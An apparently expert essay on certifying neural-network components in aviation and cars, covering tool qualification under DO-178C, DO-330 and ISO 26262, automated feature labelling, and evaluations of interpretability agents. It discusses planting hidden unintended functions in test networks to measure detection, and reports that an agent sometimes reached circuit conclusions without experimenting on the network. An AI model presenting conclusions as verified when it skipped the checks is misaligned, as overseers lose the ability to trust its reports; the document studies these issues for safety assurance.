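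Attribution and a domain coverage model work best together for finding faults. Suppose someone labelled 40 half-hidden stop signs as "no sign". If the detector misses a similar sign, attribution should rank many of those 40 images near the top, and an engineer can correct the labels and retrain. Now suppose the detector relies on poles because nearly every sign in the data stands on one. The influence is spread across thousands of images, so none of them stands out. The cause is the lack of signs on walls, and attribution can only score images that are in the data. A domain coverage model with an empty category for walls would reveal the gap.

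Attribution can also help with EASA's objective LM-11, which requires the applicant to analyse how stable the learning is under changes to the training data or the random starting weights. The applicant could use attribution to find the examples whose removal should affect the model most, then retrain without them to check. As with saliency maps, the evidence would come from the follow-up test, in this case the retraining.

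Neither approach can show that a network has no unintended behaviour. EASA expects its final checks on data and learning to support confidence that there is none, and they do rule out some causes, such as an untested part of the ODD. But the detector that ignores stop signs with a certain sticker might have learned to do so from five mislabelled photographs. Each would trace correctly to "stop signs in daylight", so the records would look complete. Attribution would probably identify the photographs if an engineer measured the detector's response to a sign with the sticker, but an engineer who knew to do that would already have found the fault.

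## Qualifying the tools that produce the explanations

An engineer who has never heard of the sticker would need a tool that searches the network for behaviour of that kind. If the tool finds nothing, a certifier has to decide how far to trust that result. Aviation and automotive standards already have a procedure for this, called tool qualification, which shows that people can rely on a tool when nobody checks its output in another way. The procedure was designed for compilers and code checkers, and it fits explanation tools less well.

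### Three criteria and five levels in aviation

Under DO-178C, a tool needs qualification if it eliminates, reduces or automates an activity that the standard requires and nobody verifies the result. The rigour depends partly on what an error in the tool could do. Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, summarises the three criteria:

1. The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. A code generator is the usual example.
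2. The tool automates a verification activity and could miss an error, and the applicant also uses its output to justify cutting back some other activity.
3. The tool could miss an error, but the applicant claims credit only for the activity it automates.

A program that checks code against a coding standard falls under criterion 3. Criterion 2 applies if an applicant uses a proof tool's results to drop some tests. As Pothon explains in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document* (2013), DO-178C relies on several layers of checking to catch errors, and an applicant who invokes criterion 2 removes a layer.

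DO-330, the companion document on tools, has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1 (the most rigorous) to TQL-5. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) gives the level for each combination.

| Software level | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 | Criterion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
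| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-5, the applicant specifies what the tool must do, installs it where engineers will use it, and shows that it meets those requirements there. The applicant needs no development records from the tool's maker. TQL-4 adds a description of everything the tool does, details of its architecture, and evidence that the tool complies with that description.

The applicant must also check that the requirements on the tool are relevant to the credit claimed. This check is important for explanation tools because a program could calculate integrated gradients correctly to six decimal places, and so meet its requirements, without being able to reveal an unintended function.

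### Tool confidence in cars

Part 8 of ISO 26262 reaches a similar result by a different method. The developer first assesses tool impact, meaning whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce an error into a safety-related product or fail to detect one, and then how likely someone is to prevent or notice the tool's mistake. The chipmaker Analog Devices lists three grades for this likelihood: high confidence (TD1), medium confidence (TD2), and everything else (TD3). The two assessments give a tool confidence level (TCL), which the software company itemis sets out as follows.

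| Could a malfunction matter? | Would someone notice it? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No (TI1) | Any answer | TCL 1, no qualification |
| Yes (TI2) | High confidence (TD1) | TCL 1, no qualification |
| Yes (TI2) | Medium confidence (TD2) | TCL 2, qualification |
| Yes (TI2) | Low confidence (TD3) | TCL 3, most rigorous qualification |

Developers can qualify a tool through a documented history of use, an evaluation of how its maker developed it, validation against the requirements of the intended use, or development to a safety standard. For tools at TCL 3, slides from the testing company TÜV SÜD on the standard's first edition list the first two methods as highly recommended for ASIL A and B, and the last two for ASIL C and D. A research tool for interpretability is unlikely to have a long safety record or to have been developed to a safety standard, so validation is the realistic option.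 Renesas, another chipmaker, already applies this part of ISO 26262 to tools for developing AI.

### One tool in three uses

Suppose a tool lists the features of the stop-sign detector and labels each one in words. The qualification level it needs depends on how the developer uses the list. The classification below involves some judgement, because DO-178C has no objectives for a network's features.

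| Use | Aviation | Automotive |
|---|---|---|
| Helping an engineer debug | No qualification | TCL 1 |
| Detecting unintended functions | Criterion 3: TQL-5 at every level | TCL 2 or TCL 3 |
| Replacing another verification activity | Criterion 2: TQL-4 at DAL A and B, TQL-5 at DAL C and D | TCL 3 |

In debugging, the engineer checks each of the tool's suggestions with a separate experiment, and the developer still runs every required test, so a wrong suggestion wastes an afternoon of the engineer's time.

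The risk is greater if the applicant tells a certifier that the tool searched for unintended functions and found none, because a function the tool missed could then enter service. A carmaker with an independent second detector might argue for medium confidence that the detector would catch what the tool missed. Without one, TCL 3 seems right, because ordinary tests seldom reveal a function that nobody thought to test for.

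In the third use, the applicant might argue that no feature responds to rain, so the detector needs fewer tests in the rain. If the tool has missed such a feature, the applicant will have cut the tests that might have exposed the mistake.

In the aviation table, the third use requires a higher tool qualification level than the second only at DAL A and B. EASA will at first accept learned components only up to DAL C, where both uses need TQL-5. For now, an applicant could therefore use an explanation to justify dropping tests without qualifying the tool more rigorously. A certifier would have good reason to ask for more than the table requires.

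Developers could also trigger criterion 1 without noticing. Motzkus and Bernhard improved a driving planner by inserting a sparse autoencoder and switching off three of its features. If an avionics company did this and left the autoencoder in the product, the tool that trained it would have produced part of the airborne software and, at DAL C, would need TQL-3.

### How a language model labels features

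The autoencoders that Paulo and Belrose trained had 131,000 features each. A person who spent five minutes on each feature would need about 11,000 hours, or roughly six years of full-time work. Researchers therefore give the job to language models, in a procedure known as automated interpretability:

1. A program runs the network on many inputs and collects those that activate the feature most strongly.
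2. A language model reads these inputs and writes a short label for the feature.
3. A language model that sees only the label predicts how strongly the feature will respond to other inputs.
4. The program calculates the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, which becomes the label's score.

Bills and colleagues introduced this procedure for single neurons in 2023. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) used it to score every neuron in only one of the study's models, because of limits on cost and time. Later versions use simpler questions, such as whether the labelled concept appears in a given text.

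A high score can hide a wrong label. Suppose a feature in the stop-sign detector responds to poles, but the language model labels it "stop sign". The test set has 100 images: 49 show a sign on a pole, 49 show neither, one shows a sign on a wall and one shows a bare pole. The label predicts the feature correctly on 98 images, and the correlation is:

(49 × 49 − 1 × 1) / (50 × 50) = 0.96

The two images that could expose the error barely change the score. A tester would first have to suspect that poles matter, then collect many more images of signs on walls and of bare poles.

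The scores have other weaknesses. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* found similar scores for trained and randomised language models. It tested models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, so the finding is not limited to tiny networks. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines shortcuts in the data used for scoring. One of its controls trains a small scoring model twice, once with the labels and once with the labels left blank. If the blank version predicts the activations nearly as well, the score is a poor measure of the labels. An assessor could ask for the same control.

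### Agents that run the experiments

Since at least 2024, researchers have also used language models as agents that choose experiments, run them and revise their explanations. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) tested one such agent on six circuits that people had already explained. The agent made about 14 tool calls per component, and its explanations came fairly close to the published ones. But a language model that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass did about as well.

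*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a language model agent on 84 small circuits whose 163 components have known roles. The agent observes a component, proposes a role for it, and tests the proposal by intervening on the network. It then assigns the component to one of five categories and describes the whole circuit's task. The paper also tests the agent on ten components of Llama 3 8B that help the model add three numbers.

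| Language model in the agent | Component category correct | Circuit's task correct | Code ran without error | Roles correct in Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | Not tested |

The first column slightly overstates the agents' skill, since always choosing the most common category would be right 44% of the time. Companies have released stronger models since then, so today's rates are probably higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results matter more to a certifier than any single percentage. It was the best at identifying the small circuits' tasks, but it got only one role right in the naturally trained model, where it often mistook signals that merely accompany the answer for causes of it. Success on a benchmark is therefore weak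 evidence that a tool will work on an applicant's network.

An agent can also give a good answer without experimenting on the network. Khan and colleagues gave the same tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, without prescribing the steps. It identified the task as often as their own agent did, but intervened on the network in only 15 of 31 cases. In four cases, it worked out the task from the examples and never loaded the network. Anyone who qualifies such a tool should inspect the log of its experiments as well as its conclusions.

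### Why such tools are hard to qualify

To test a verification tool, an applicant needs cases with known correct answers, which researchers often lack for explanations. Haklay and colleagues re-examined a component that an earlier paper had described as attending to the previous word. In 150 new examples, the previous word received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent scored against the published description would have lost marks for rejecting it, perhaps unfairly.

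Published circuits are also poor test cases because the agent may already know them. Its underlying language model, Claude Opus 4.1, could list the parts of GPT-2 small's name-completing circuit and their roles from memory. To see how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed its experimental results with shuffled ones. Its accuracy dropped sharply once the shuffled share exceeded 70%, so it did use the evidence. At 50% or 60% its accuracy hardly dropped, either because the agent filled in the gaps from memory or because the pattern was still visible through the noise. An applicant's own network will not be in any model's training data, so a score on published circuits probably overstates how well the agent would do on that network.

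A language model is also a network that nobody can trace, and it is usually far larger than the network it explains. This doesn't rule out qualifying it at TQL-5, which treats the tool as a black box, but it does seem to rule out TQL-4, because nobody can describe everything a language model does. According to Pothon, an applicant whose tool lacks the necessary records can qualify it at TQL-5 and claim credit only for the activity it automates. At DAL A or B, an applicant could then use a language model to look for unintended functions but could not use its findings to justify dropping any tests.

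Tools written as ordinary code are easier to qualify. A program that swaps activations or calculates gradients has requirements, source code and expected results like any other program, so DO-330 fits it well.

Version changes are another problem, because the FAA expects the applicant to analyse the effect of any change to a qualified tool or its environment. When a language model's weights change, the only way to do this is to repeat the tests. If the applicant uses the model through a supplier's online service, the supplier may update or withdraw it at any time. An applicant could avoid this by downloading an open-weight model, freezing it, and archiving it with the other certification records.

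Even a frozen model may give different answers to the same input. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* reports that scoring identical inputs a second time reproduced only 6.5% of the values exactly in one set of texts, although the correlation between the two rounds was 0.997. An applicant could handle differences this small by writing a tolerance into the tool's requirements. Variation in an agent's conclusions is harder to accommodate. Haklay and colleagues found that the way the agent grouped components differed substantially between runs. The applicant should at least fix the number of runs in advance and report all of them.

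### Test networks with known circuits

Researchers can test a tool on a network they built themselves, because they already know how it works. Tracr, released in 2023, is a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer. The program specifies what each part computes, so an explanation is right if it matches the program. But the compiled weights are very different from those of a trained network, and a tool might find the circuit only because the circuit is so tidy.

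InterpBench reduces this problem by training new networks to follow the compiled circuits. It makes Geiger and colleagues' interchange intervention training stricter by also penalising any contribution from outside the circuit. The resulting weights and activations are close to those of ordinary networks. Khan and colleagues built their 84 test cases from these networks and added a written description of each component's role.

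The 2025 MIB benchmark compares methods of finding circuits. According to Khan and colleagues, its two measures are based on how faithfully a proposed circuit matches the full model. A tool could score well on both and still mislabel the circuit's parts, so an applicant who relies on labels would also need a test like the one by Khan and colleagues.

These networks are very different from a stop-sign detector. The 84 circuits have fewer than two components on average, and they do tasks such as counting, sorting and matching symbols. An applicant would get more relevant evidence by training copies of the actual detector's design with deliberately planted unintended functions and counting how many of those functions the tool finds.

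### What 95 out of 100 would prove

Suppose the applicant plants 100 unintended functions, each in a separate copy of the detector, and the tool finds 95. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range of detection rates compatible with this result at 95% confidence:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With *p* = 0.95, *n* = 100 and *z* = 1.96, the interval runs from about 89% to 98%. A cautious assessor would therefore assume that the tool misses 11% of such functions. To support a claim that it misses fewer than 1%, the applicant would have to plant about 300 functions and find them all.

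The assessor can use the detection rate to judge a clean report. If engineers thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance of one such function in the real detector, the chance after a clean report, ignoring false alarms, is:

(0.2 × 0.11) / (0.2 × 0.11 + 0.8) = 2.7%

That reduction is useful, but it applies only to functions like those the applicant planted. Suppose visible marks such as stickers triggered all the planted functions, but the real detector has learned to rely on poles, and the tool finds only 30% of faults of that kind. The same clean report would then lower the chance from 20% to just 15%, and nobody would know, because the applicant planted no such faults.

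The total can also hide a weakness on one kind of function. If the planted set contained ten functions of each of ten kinds, and all five misses were of one kind, the tool found only half of that kind, with an interval from 24% to 76%. The applicant should report results for each kind separately and have someone outside the tool's team choose the functions. The applicant should also include clean copies, with no planted functions, to count false alarms, because a tool that flagged every network would find all 100 planted functions.

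Pothon describes a related difficulty with tools that check automatically generated code. A requirement that such a tool detect undocumented functions is hard to write except in general terms, so confidence in the tool comes largely from its test cases. A code checker can compare the code with a design, but a tool that searches a network for unintended functions usually has no such design, so confidence in it depends more on whether it finds functions planted as tests.

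### Verifying an explanation independently

EASA's September 2026 paper for Asia-Pacific regulators proposes that a tool may not need qualification if someone verifies its outputs "fully and independently". Where nobody verifies the outputs in this way and safety work depends on them, EASA would expect the applicant to qualify the tool, with more rigour for greater risks. This extends the DO-178C principle to AI-based tools, and more detailed guidance may follow. A presentation by Waller lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate line of EASA's work for 2024 to 2027. For other industries, ELISA notes that the draft of ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

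EASA's paper does not define independent verification for an explanation. Asking a second language model for its opinion would probably not be enough. Pothon argues that two unqualified tools earn no more credit than one, although authorities have sometimes accepted a pair of them for simple jobs such as comparing files. He also expects dissimilar tools to share no code libraries. The agents built by Haklay and colleagues and by Khan and colleagues share a library, TransformerLens, which they use to look inside networks. Two language models may also have learned the same mistakes from similar training data.

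A person who finds the label plausible adds little either, as the experiments with planted defects and saliency maps showed. The reviewer has to test the label against the network. If the agent says that a feature represents the face of the stop sign, the reviewer can predict the effect of swapping that feature between two images, then run the swap with a small conventional program. The applicant would need to qualify only that program, however the agent arrived at the label. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) explored the same idea for verifiers, which can output a proof for a much simpler program to check. Where researchers can turn an explanation into such a proof, nobody has to trust the tool that produced the explanation.

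Haklay and colleagues tried a check that needs no human labels. If an agent is right that two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. They scored groups of heads on a scale from −1 to 1, where a higher score means that heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. Human experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groups between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's groups averaged close to zero. The check distinguishes sensible groupings from random ones, but the expert scores are too low to serve as a pass mark.

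All these checks require the tool to have reported something. When it reports nothing, the reviewer has no label to test and no swap to run. Fully verifying a clean report would mean repeating the search by another method, which the reviewer would also need a reason to trust. EASA's exemption could therefore cover a language model that proposes labels for people to test, but not one whose failure to find anything is used as evidence.
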